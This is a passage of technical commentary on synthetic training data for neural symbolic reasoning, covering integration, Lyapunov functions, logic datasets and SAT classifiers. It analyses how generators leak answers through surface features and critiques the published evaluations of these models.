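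The table of results supports part of this argument. Adding by-parts problems to the backward training data raised accuracy on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%, although the model still had not trained on any forward problems. More varied training therefore helped with an unfamiliar generator. The later rise to 94.3% came from adding forward problems to the training data, so the forward test set no longer measured performance on an unfamiliar generator. Lample and Charton had no fourth generator to test on.

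Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, raise the same doubt about whether mixing forward and backward problems removes the overfitting or only encodes "both sets of patterns". The second possibility is realistic because backward problems average 70 symbols and forward ones 19. A model could often identify the generator from a problem's length and then favor a short or long answer accordingly. The mixed model's high scores cannot rule this out.

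Barket and colleagues built another generator from the Risch algorithm, a procedure for finding integrals or proving that no elementary one exists. The generator chooses expressions that meet the algorithm's conditions for having an elementary integral, and its settings give some control over the lengths of problems and answers. Barket and colleagues also suggested using the test suite kept by the company behind Maple as an outside check. The suite grew partly out of users' bug reports and requests, and it has 8,174 suitable problems, which is enough to test a large model but too few to train one.

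In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) drew equal amounts of data from six generators and thinned out expressions of similar form. Their models predict which of Maple's integration methods will work on a problem. Maple then does the integration, so a wrong prediction can waste time but cannot produce a wrong integral. However, the test problems came from the same six generators as the training data. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) still lists the lack of benchmark datasets as an obstacle to comparing methods and judging how well they generalise.

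### Planting Lyapunov functions

Backward generation is most useful where no general method can solve the forward problem. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) applied it to the stability of dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how quantities change over time. A system is stable at a resting point if it stays close to that point whenever it starts close enough. One way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. Mathematicians have no general method for finding such functions.

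The generator picks V first and then builds equations under which V never increases. The easiest choice is to make the system move straight downhill on V. For V = x² + y², this gives

rate of change of x = −2x, rate of change of y = −2y.

But a solver could then recover V by integrating the two equations, which is much easier than finding a Lyapunov function in general. To prevent this, the generator multiplies each rate by a random function that is never negative and adds random sideways motion, which leaves V unchanged. Multiplying the first rate by y² and adding the sideways motion (−2xy, 2x²), for example, gives

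rate of change of x = −2xy² − 2xy, rate of change of y = −2y + 2x².

V now changes at the rate −4x²y² − 4y², which is never positive, so V is still a Lyapunov function. Integrating the two equations separately no longer gives V.

The sideways motion can also give away the answer. A standard way to construct it uses directions of length one, which requires dividing by the steepness of V. In the example, this would put √(x² + y²) in the denominators and nearly reveal the answer. Alfarano and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the directions have length one. Finally, the generator simplifies the equations to obscure patterns left by the construction.

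They illustrate the value of this step with polynomials. A model asked for the whole-number roots of 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) can read them off, but multiplying out gives

2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

Every whole-number root must still divide 210, which is a weaker clue. This holds for any such polynomial, however it was made, so it is an inherent regularity.

Alfarano and colleagues used forward problems to test whether a model had merely learned to invert the generator. They drew random polynomial systems and kept those for which an existing algorithm found a Lyapunov function. A model trained on backward polynomial systems solved 100% of new backward problems and 73% of the forward ones. The researchers argue that a model that had merely learned to invert the generator would have scored close to zero on the forward problems.

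The result is much better than the 27.5% for integration, but the argument is too strong. The backward-trained integration model also scored well above zero on forward problems, yet Lample and Charton concluded that it had learned a property of its generator. A score of 73% shows that the model doesn't depend entirely on its generator, but it may still depend partly on it.

On another forward test set, the model had to find barrier functions, a related task with looser conditions, and it solved 35% of the problems. After Alfarano and colleagues added 300 such problems to the million backward ones in the training data, it solved 89%, and its score on the Lyapunov problems rose to 83%. Three hundred problems seem unlikely to have taught the model the whole task, so it had probably already learned much of what it needed from the backward data.

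The best evidence comes from random systems with no planted answer, where the model has no construction to invert. The model with the 300 added problems found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best earlier method. Even a perfect solver would score well below 100%, because most random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function. The benefit of backward generation is less clear, since a model trained only on forward barrier problems reached 8.0%. For non-polynomial systems, existing algorithms could not supply forward training data. A model trained mostly on backward problems found Lyapunov functions for 12.7% of these systems, compared with 3.5% for the best earlier method.

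### Planting first integrals

A first integral is a quantity that stays constant as a system moves, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to find first integrals for systems of two equations. Their generator picks the constant quantities first, then solves for equations that keep them constant. For instance, if x² + y has to stay constant, y must change at −2x times the rate of x.

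The generator simplifies its expressions and rejects systems in which one variable changes independently of the other. These steps remove some easy problems but can leave other traces of the construction. One of the paper's examples is

rate of change of x = (xy + 2y) / (2tx² + 4tx + ty),
rate of change of y = (−2x²y − 4xy) / (2tx² + 4tx + ty),

where t is time. The model correctly found that x² + y is constant. The equations look difficult, but dividing the second by the first cancels the denominator and leaves −2x, from which x² + y follows in one line. The quantity ty/(x + 2) is also constant, and planting both quantities would produce exactly these equations, including the shared denominator. Dividing the equations is a valid method for any such system, but it works so neatly here because the planted quantity is short and does not involve time. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether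 their model relies on this.

Their main comparison has the same weakness as the 2019 contest with Mathematica. Both of its test sets, one of ordinary problems and one of harder ones, came from the same backward generator as the training data. On the harder problems, the best version of the model solved 63.7% and Mathematica 23.3%. On the ordinary ones they were nearly equal, at 74.7% and 74.0%. Mathematica also had a different task, because the command they used looks for complete solutions to the equations.

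The researchers made a forward test set from 1,000 equations that a specialised program had solved with its most thorough search. The answers often contain dozens of operations, while answers in the main training data have at most six. For this test, they trained a second model on 340,000 backward problems whose planted answers imitated about 2,000 of the specialised program's answers. The model solved 28.4% of the test set, and 35.4% after they added 7,000 forward problems to its training data. The program's two faster searches solved 9.8% and 22.6%.

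The second model's score does not measure how well purely backward training generalizes, because that model's training data imitated answers from the forward generator. The main model's score could be compared with the 27.5% for integration and the 73% for Lyapunov functions, but Zhong and colleagues say only that the model performed poorly.

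## Rule counts in a logic dataset

The integration generators cover different kinds of expression, so failures to generalize from one to another are hard to interpret. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner test with two generators of logic problems. Both can produce any problem in the same small family, called SimpleLogic.

A SimpleLogic problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has facts ("Alice is tender"), if-then rules with one to three conditions ("If tender, then homely", "If homely, then proud") and a query ("Alice is proud?"). The answer is yes if the query follows from the facts and rules, and no otherwise. The adjectives mean nothing beyond what the rules state, so outside knowledge doesn't help.

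A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem by adding the conclusion of each rule whose conditions all hold, and repeating until nothing new appears. Here "homely" appears in the first round and "proud" in the second, so the proof has depth 2. For an unprovable query, the depth is how far a solver has to search before every possible proof fails. SimpleLogic problems have depths from 0 to 6.

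### Choosing the rules first or the answers first

If a generator drew uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic problems, over 99.99% of them would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Both generators therefore choose a problem's size before filling it in.

The rule-first generator picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, with up to four rules per adjective. It then fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a random adjective as the query, and computes the label by forward chaining, without planting an answer.

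The label-first generator plants the answers by labeling each adjective true or false with a coin toss. It then arranges the adjectives in levels and makes the true ones on the first level the facts. Each adjective on a higher level gets a rule that derives it from adjectives with the same label on the level below. The generator then adds random rules, but rejects any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. As a result, every true adjective has a proof and no false one does. The rejection step is the same as in naive planting for SAT, because "if a and b, then c" is the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c.

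Zhang and colleagues took 560,000 problems from each generator, 80,000 at each proof depth, and set some aside for testing. They trained BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018, to answer yes or no. The table gives its accuracy in percent at each depth.

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
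| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

Both models did very well on new problems from their own generator and failed on the other generator's problems. The rule-first model answered at least 96% of label-first problems correctly up to depth 3, so some of what it learned carried over. The label-first model got a third of the one-step rule-first problems wrong. Its accuracy then rose from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, although longer proofs should be harder for a model that works through the steps. This suggests that it was guessing from features that fit the labels better at greater depths.

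BERT was large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues wrote down a set of weights with which it carries out forward chaining. The first layer reads the text, and each later layer performs one round of chaining. With these weights, BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them.

A model trained on problems from both generators scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from the same mixture. On a variant of the label-first generator that creates more alternative proofs, its score fell to 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6.

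### What the number of rules gives away

In rule-first problems, 49.9% of the queries are provable when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% are provable when there are 80. A solver that counts the rules and answers "yes" whenever there are more than about 40 will therefore do better than chance without reading any of them.

Part of this leak is inherent in the problems, because adding a rule or a fact can make more adjectives provable but can never invalidate an existing proof. The average rule length is also informative, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

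Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that such patterns should appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them. Their argument compares a problem with a longer version of itself, but a dataset contains different problems, and a generator can link their length to the answer in other ways. Their own label-first recipe assigns each label by coin toss and draws the number of rules separately, so the rule count should reveal little about the answer. They did measure a correlation in the label-first data, but it may come from later selecting equal numbers of problems at each depth.

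The strength of the correlation depends on the generator. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of provable queries rises with the number of rules in both datasets, but along different curves. A model that learns one curve will misjudge problems from the other generator.

### Balancing by resampling

To test whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-first data in which the count does not reveal whether a problem is provable. The obvious method, discarding provable problems at every rule count where they are the majority, would leave few long problems. It would keep only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, compared with 6,822 of the problems with 38 rules.

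They therefore kept the size of the dataset and the distribution of rule counts unchanged, so they had to generate many more problems and discard most of them. If a share s of the problems with a given rule count has the rarer label, the generator has to make at least 0.5/s times as many. At 80 rules, s is 7.3% and the factor is about 7. Balancing every count up to 80 took 10 times the usual sampling, or 5.6 million problems and 20 hours on a 40-core computer. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the usual sampling, so they left the longest tenth of the problems unbalanced.

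The table shows the accuracy in percent at depth 6.

| Training data | Rule-first test | Balanced test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points when the rule count stopped being informative. The model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on the same test, so the balanced problems are probably somewhat harder in themselves. The remaining 4.6 points are a better estimate of how much the original model relied on the count than the full 7.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute entirely to that reliance.

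Balancing raised accuracy on label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is good evidence that the leak had hindered learning. But the balanced model scored 26 points lower on label-first problems than on the kind it was trained on, so the rule count explains only part of the failure.

### Can a generator remove all such features?

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all these features together is computationally infeasible, because a combination of features predicts the label better than any one of them. They calculated the minimum extra sampling needed to balance a single combination of values.

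| Problems with | Provable | Extra sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same rule length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These drawbacks apply only to the method of generating finished problems and discarding most of them. All three features describe the facts and rules, not the query. A generator could write the facts and rules first, then toss a coin to decide whether to ask about a provable or an unprovable adjective. The label would then be independent of every property of the facts and rules, including those nobody has thought of.

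Some generators already work roughly this way. In *RobustLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) kept a similar number of statements for each label within every set of facts and rules. *To See the Unseen* (2026) describes a rule-first generator that picks a provable query with probability 0.5.

The method requires generating extra problems, because it can use only those that contain both provable and unprovable adjectives. With 110 rules, fewer than 0.5% of random queries are unprovable. A problem has at most 30 adjectives, so at most about 15% of these problems can contain an unprovable one. The generator would have to make about seven times as many problems at that length, instead of more than 100 times as many. Controlling more properties of the facts and rules would not increase this number further.

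Features that involve the query can still give away the answer. For example, an adjective that is the conclusion of many rules is more likely to be provable than one that is the conclusion of none. Sanyal and colleagues also found that balancing labels did not produce robust models. Their models were almost perfect on new problems from the training generator but inconsistent after small edits, such as changing "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" to "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round".

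Some function of the text will always predict the label, because the facts, rules and query determine the answer and forward chaining computes it quickly. The claim that nobody can remove every statistical feature is therefore literally true but not very informative. For a benchmark, it matters whether any remaining features are easier for a model to learn than the reasoning itself.

### Pairs with almost the same counts

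Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, reduced the leaks by editing problems instead of discarding them. To make a provable problem unprovable, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails and adds others to keep the complexity about the same. To make an unprovable problem provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and deletes another with the same conclusion. This produces matched pairs, which the section on learned satisfiability classifiers covers for SAT formulas.

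The table shows the correlation between each of three features and the label in rule-first data. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Original problems | Edited problems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Average rule length | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

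The number of times the query appears revealed more about the label than the number of rules did, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their calculation. The values in the last column are low because opposite correlations cancel. A model that could tell edited problems from original ones could use the rule count in both groups, just as a model trained on mixed integration problems could recognise the generator from the length. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complicated features may still reveal the label.

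They trained small 8-layer networks on rule-first problems and tested them on label-first ones. Adding the edited problems raised accuracy by an average of about 7 points up to depth 6 when the networks also learned to write out derivations. Without that extra training, the average change was −0.6 points, with a wide margin of error. They suggest that removing the shortcuts can leave a network with no signal it can learn from.

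Even with edited problems, derivations and a design that let the network read the whole problem at once, an 8-layer network scored only 62% on label-first problems of depth 6, compared with 95% on rule-first ones. The simple correlations had almost disappeared from its training data, so they cannot explain most of this gap. Increasing the layers to 128 helped much more. At the problem depths seen in training, the largest networks solved label-first problems about as well by answering directly as by writing out the steps. BERT may therefore also have failed partly because training did not find suitable weights in a network with so few layers, even though such weights exist.

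### Breaking one axiom of a valid proof

A newer generator, ScaleLogic, builds the wrong answers from proofs too. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a source of training problems for language models. Each problem usually offers four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from the given axioms (facts and rules).

The generator works backward from each conclusion. It adds a rule that would yield the conclusion, then rules that would yield that rule's conditions, and so on to the chosen depth, where it adds facts. Each step uses new predicates (properties such as "is a mammal"), so every conclusion has only one proof. The generator leaves one of the four proofs intact and damages one randomly chosen axiom in each of the others. It either deletes the axiom or, if the problem's logic includes "not", reverses one of its statements, for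 example from "Alice is a cat" to "Alice is not a cat".

It then merges all the axioms, adds up to five distracting rules, replaces the predicates with random five-letter strings, draws new names, and shuffles the axioms and candidates. Random strings prevent a model from using word meanings, and shuffling hides the order of construction. The four candidates share one set of axioms, so the total number of rules or facts cannot distinguish them.

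Deleting an axiom can still leave a clue to the answer. Suppose every rule has a single condition, so that a proof of depth D consists of one fact and D rules. With probability 1/(D + 1), the generator deletes the rule that yields the candidate itself. That candidate then never appears as a conclusion, except in distracting rules, and a solver can rule it out at a glance. This leak is serious only for short proofs, which are easy anyway. The check raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to about 47% for one-step proofs, but only to about 27% for 16-step proofs.

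When Wang and colleagues describe their shortcut controls, they argue from the dataset's design and report no partial-input baseline. They checked the labels of 1,000 problems from every configuration with the theorem prover Z3 and found no errors. They also examined the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Of 2,000 attempts at eight-step problems, 1,768 gave the right answer, and in 89.4% of those the model's earlier statements supported it. This is strong evidence that the model mostly worked through the proofs, although about a tenth of the correct answers lacked full written support.

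Another of their experiments shows that a score on the training generator can be a poor measure of wider ability. A model trained to imitate correct proofs scored 97.3% on new ScaleLogic problems, compared with 90.3% for reinforcement learning. But its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while reinforcement learning raised that average to 55.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to overspecialisation and forgetting, not to a leak.

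### Leaks from selecting by depth

Choosing which problems to keep can create a leak that the original generator did not have. Selecting equal numbers of problems at each depth is supposed to stop easy problems from dominating. For unprovable queries, Zhang and colleagues measured depth by searching backward from the query. Vompa and Tammet found that in most of the unprovable problems selected this way, forward chaining stopped after only a few rounds, so a long run suggested that the query was provable. They fixed this by balancing unprovable problems on the number of forward rounds instead.

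Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Certify What You Plant* when they studied whether models learn more from problems that require long proofs. A generator may plant a five-step proof in a problem that also has a shorter proof, or several proofs with no step in common. In FLD×2, a training set of synthetic logic problems, problems with a stated depth of 5 had only about two steps that every proof must include.

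Training on problems whose steps were nearly all necessary made no clear difference to how well models told true statements from false ones in 14 repeated runs, once Juran and colleagues balanced negation in both training sets. Before that, it had seemed to work better, raising accuracy on one outside test by 11 points. But selecting deep proofs had made the word "not" a clue to the label, because those proofs more often ended by contradicting a negated statement.

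Juran and colleagues found a much stronger version of the same leak in ProofWriter, a widely used dataset of logic problems in English. In its test set, 96% of the statements that contradict the facts and rules contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow from them. A partial-input baseline that checks only whether the statement contains a negation scores 94.5% at telling the two apart. Models trained on problems in the style of FLD×2 did better on ProofWriter than models trained on Juran and colleagues' own mixture. But they did worse on the 22 test problems where the negation clue gives the wrong answer, by 17 points for the smallest models and 10 for the largest.

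## Learned satisfiability classifiers

A neural network can learn from examples to label formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but it may rely on a clue like the rule count in SimpleLogic. The obvious clue in SAT formulas is the number of clauses, because adding a clause can remove solutions but never create one. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) designed a generator to rule out such clues before training their network, NeuroSAT. They expected that a network trained on formulas whose surface statistics reveal the answer would fail on formulas from other sources.

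### Twins that differ in one literal

The generator makes formulas in pairs:

1. Draw a clause length, slightly above four literals on average.
2. Pick that many different variables at random and negate each with probability 1/2.
3. Add the clause to the formula and run a conventional SAT solver.
4. Repeat until the solver reports that the formula has no solution. This is the unsatisfiable twin.
5. Copy the formula and reverse one literal in the last clause. This is the satisfiable twin.

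The last step always works. The formula still had solutions before the last clause, and that clause ruled out all of them, so each of those solutions makes every literal in it false. Reversing any one literal makes the clause true again. For example, the clauses

(a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b)

force c to be true and b to be false. Adding (b ∨ ¬c) creates a contradiction, while adding (b ∨ c) does not.

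The twins match in number of clauses, clause lengths, how often each variable appears, and which variables share clauses. Any predictor that ignores negation signs therefore gives both twins the same label and scores exactly 50%.

The twins differ in how often one variable is negated. In the example, c appears twice unnegated and once negated in the unsatisfiable twin, but three times unnegated and never negated in the satisfiable twin. Satisfiable twins tend to have more lopsided counts because solutions usually agree with the more common literal, as in naively planted formulas. But the effect is tiny. With 40 variables, each variable appears about 20 times, and its negated and unnegated counts typically differ by four or five by chance alone. Reversing a literal changes that difference by two, for one variable out of 40.

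The pairing also makes the dataset narrow. Every unsatisfiable formula in it has an assignment that violates only one clause, which is not true of unsatisfiable formulas in general.

### Reading solutions out of the network

NeuroSAT treats a formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause, and an edge between each clause and the literals in it. Each node carries a list of 128 numbers. In each round, the clauses update their numbers from their literals, and then the literals update theirs from their clauses and their own negations. After the last round, the network converts each literal's numbers into a score and averages the scores to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. Renaming variables or reordering clauses doesn't affect the prediction, so the network can't use the order in which the generator wrote the formula.

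Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. On the satisfiable formulas it classified correctly, the scores stayed low for several rounds and then jumped almost all at once.

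To test whether the jump meant the network had found a solution, the researchers sorted the literals' lists of numbers into two clusters. They set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments satisfied every clause in 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as the network had classified correctly.

These assignments are much stronger evidence than the accuracy, because a majority vote on the literal counts would get roughly 65% of the variables right and have practically no chance of getting all 40 right in one formula.

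The same trained network also solved problems unlike its training data:

| Satisfiable test problems | Rounds | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 variables, same generator | 26 | 70% |
| 200 variables, same generator | 26 | under 10% |
| 200 variables, same generator | about 100 | 25% |
| Graph problems written as formulas | 512 | 85% |

The last row covers 4,888 problems about colourings, cliques, dominating sets and vertex covers. Survey Propagation solved none of them on its own. The graphs had only ten vertices on average, so the result shows transfer to a different structure but not to hard problems. It also doesn't measure false alarms, because Selsam and colleagues dropped the unsatisfiable graph problems.

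In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) retrained NeuroSAT separately on each of seven families of formulas and tested it on new formulas from the same family. On medium-sized formulas, it scored 78.0% on the paired formulas, 84.9% on random 3-SAT, 89.4% on clique problems and between 96.8% and 99.8% on the other four families. Li and colleagues attribute the low score on the paired formulas to the fact that the two formulas in each pair differ by a single literal. The higher scores on the other families could come from easier problems or from surface clues, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. But networks trained on the paired formulas transferred best to the other families, which suggests that the pairing forced them to learn something more general.

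### A network that looks for the planted contradiction

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same architecture on formulas with a planted contradiction and called the result NeuroUNSAT. For the contradictions, they used three small sets of clauses that have no solution. Two of the sets express the pigeonhole principle, for instance that three pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only two holes. Each set contained three to nine clauses, and the full formulas had 40 variables.

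To make a pair, the generator negates one literal in the contradictory set, which makes the set satisfiable, and adds random clauses until the whole formula becomes unsatisfiable. It then negates a literal in the last clause added, which produces the satisfiable twin. Restoring the original contradictory set in that twin produces the unsatisfiable one.

NeuroUNSAT classified 100% of its test formulas correctly, while NeuroSAT classified 85% correctly on a separate test. In 98% of cases, the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster. The network had learned to find the planted set and check whether it was intact, instead of searching for an assignment. Selsam and colleagues believe it simply memorised the three patterns, and they did not expect it to recognise other contradictions.

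These twins also differ in only one literal, so pairing equalised the same surface counts as before. Pairing did not prevent the shortcut, because the literal that decided the label always lay inside one of three familiar patterns. In NeuroSAT's data, by contrast, the reason for a contradiction varies between formulas and can involve clauses anywhere in the formula.

Finding a contradictory set proves that a formula is unsatisfiable. It becomes a shortcut here because the network also classifies any formula without these three patterns as satisfiable. Selsam and colleagues did not report how NeuroUNSAT performs on NeuroSAT's formulas, but such a classifier should classify nearly all of them as satisfiable and score about 50%.

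### Swapping the conclusions of two entailments

One formula entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, trained networks to decide whether a premise entails a conclusion. They first examined a generator that draws random formulas and keeps equal numbers of true and false entailments. The true entailments had much more restrictive premises than the false ones, and their conclusions contained fewer variables missing from the premise.

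Both clues come partly from the nature of entailment itself. A premise that is true in fewer situations entails more conclusions, and a conclusion is less likely to follow if it depends on a variable the premise never mentions.

To remove such clues, Evans and colleagues searched a large collection of true entailments for pairs that become false when their conclusions are swapped. For example, p entails p ∨ q, and ¬p ∧ ¬q entails ¬q. After the swap, p does not entail ¬q, and ¬p ∧ ¬q does not entail p ∨ q. Each of the four formulas appears once in a true entailment and once in a false one, so a predictor given only the premise or only the conclusion can do no better than chance on the complete set.

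The table compares averages for true and false entailments under the two methods.

| Feature | Random, true | Random, false | Swapped, true | Swapped, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments that satisfy the premise | 3.7 | 10.3 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Premises whose main connective is "and" | 35% | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| Conclusions whose main connective is "and" | 13% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| Variables in the conclusion but not the premise | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.60 |

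Swapping makes every feature of a single formula identical for true and false entailments. The feature in the last row involves both formulas, so it still differs. As with balanced SAT formulas, the repair removes the first-order leak but leaves one that involves pairs.

Evans and colleagues measured how much the symbol counts still gave away, using two baselines that average over the symbols on each side and ignore their order. The simpler baseline adds separate contributions from the two sides and scored 51.4% on the easier test set and 50.0% on the harder one. The other can combine information from both sides and scored 57.1% and 51.0%. A transformer scored about the same as the second baseline, at 56.8% and 50.8%, so it may have learned little beyond symbol counts. A network that follows the grammatical structure of the formulas reached 77.8% and 74.2%.

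The best network, PossibleWorldNet, scored 98.6% and 96.7%. It evaluates both formulas in up to 256 randomly generated "worlds" and combines the results. Evans and colleagues estimate that trying 256 random assignments alone finds a counterexample 97.2% of the time on the harder set, whose problems average fewer than six variables. Swapping conclusions had made the surface counts almost useless, but the problems were still small enough to solve by sampling. Sampling is a legitimate method, but it becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

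### Small edits that fool NeuroSAT

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested NeuroSAT with edits that provably keep the label:

- In a satisfiable formula, they add or remove literals but leave at least one literal in each clause that a known solution makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, they delete literals without emptying any clause, because a shorter clause is harder to satisfy.
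- They also add clauses to unsatisfiable formulas, which cannot create a solution.

An attack program used the network's gradients to choose the most damaging edits. It could change up to 5% of the literals and, when it added clauses, increase their number by up to 25%. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Variables | Unedited | Random edits | Targeted edits | Targeted edits after extra training |
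|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 39.4 | 44.4 |

The extra training, which included edited formulas, helped only a little. Satisfiable formulas were the most vulnerable. Changing 0.2% of the literals, about two in a formula with 40 variables, made the network miss more than half of these formulas. Random edits of the same size made almost no difference.

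Geisler and colleagues suggest that NeuroSAT may have learned spurious features or an easier version of the problem, but they also consider that it may lack the capacity to do better. Their version of the generator makes the satisfiable formula in each pair by leaving out the last clause instead of changing a literal, so the two formulas differ by one clause. That difference is too small to explain much of the network's accuracy.

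NeuroSAT can fail on satisfiable formulas without relying on a spurious feature. It answers "unsatisfiable" unless it finds a solution, so an attack only has to make its search fail. The edits preserve one known solution but may destroy others, and they may lead the search toward a dead end. Geisler and colleagues found that the edited formulas are hard specifically for the attacked model, which is consistent with its search having particular weaknesses.

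The results on unsatisfiable formulas are more troubling. If the network searches for a solution and finds none, it should answer "unsatisfiable", which is correct. Yet deleting literals made it answer "satisfiable" in about 30% of cases, although no solution existed. Its jump in confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that it has found a solution.

### An implicit search for the fewest violations

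MaxSAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, even if no assignment satisfies them all. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) argue that networks of this kind carry out a MaxSAT search. On formulas from Selsam's generator with 40 variables and about 228 clauses, a random assignment violates 21 clauses on average. As one of their networks ran, the number of violated clauses fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as it does in ordinary step-by-step optimisation. The network solved 79.0% of the satisfiable formulas. On 95.6% of the unsatisfiable ones, it reached an assignment that violated only one clause, the minimum possible.

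That network was trained on example assignments, so it is less surprising that it searches. But Mojžíšek and colleagues also trained networks on labels alone, as Selsam and colleagues had, and again found that the literals separated into two clusters. In the version closest to NeuroSAT, the clusters gave solutions to 59.2% of the satisfiable formulas.

A search that improves an assignment step by step can get stuck, which would explain why small targeted edits do so much damage. Running one of the networks for up to 125 rounds from five random starting points raised its accuracy from 84% to 93%, as one would expect if only some runs get stuck. Using a different approach, Li and colleagues similarly concluded that their networks behaved like greedy local search and failed to learn the backtracking that complete solvers use.

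Mojžíšek and colleagues infer the procedure from the network's behaviour and have not yet derived it from the trained weights. They also tested only random formulas. Still, a network that relied on a surface clue would probably not produce assignments with so few violated clauses. The most plausible reading of these results is that NeuroSAT learned a real but fragile search method.

### Labelling formulas without a solver

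Selsam's generator runs a SAT solver after adding each clause, which becomes slow for large formulas. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, propose instead building each formula to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable by design. For formulas with 250 variables, their program makes one of each in about 9 milliseconds, compared with 4 seconds for generating random formulas and labelling them with a solver.

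For a satisfiable formula, the program picks an assignment and then decides how many literals in each clause should agree with it. It draws these numbers from the distribution found in the satisfiable formulas of a target benchmark. For an unsatisfiable formula, it picks a few variables, usually three in the case of 3-SAT, and adds a clause for every possible combination of negations:

(a ∨ b ∨ c), (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), and so on.

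Every assignment violates exactly one of these eight clauses, so the formula has no solution. The program fills the rest of the formula with clauses built around a random assignment, using the distribution from the benchmark's unsatisfiable formulas.

The eight clauses are an obvious potential leak. In a random 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 852 clauses, the expected number of pairs of clauses that use the same three variables is about 0.28, so eight clauses on the same three variables practically never occur by chance. A program could therefore label the generated formulas almost perfectly by counting how often each set of three variables appears, much as NeuroUNSAT looked for its three planted patterns.

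The filler clauses may also leak the label. Like other planted clauses, they can make the literal counts lopsided. The program uses different distributions for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so the strength of this bias could differ between them.

Gal and colleagues tested their networks on benchmark formulas that a solver had labelled, which is the right kind of test for such leaks. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, their best network classified 64.0% of small 3-SAT formulas correctly. A network that had learned only to detect the eight clauses would have called every benchmark formula satisfiable and scored 50%, so this one had learned something more. It was trained to predict assignments as well as labels, which may have helped.

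But 64.0% is far below the 94% to 96% that Li and colleagues' networks reached on small 3-SAT formulas after training on formulas labelled by a solver. The comparison is rough because those networks trained on 160,000 formulas and had different designs. Training on planted formulas that did not imitate the benchmark left accuracy near 50%. Gal and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch with the benchmark, but a network that had learned to spot the planted contradictions would give the same result. They also warn that models may overfit to artifacts of the generator.

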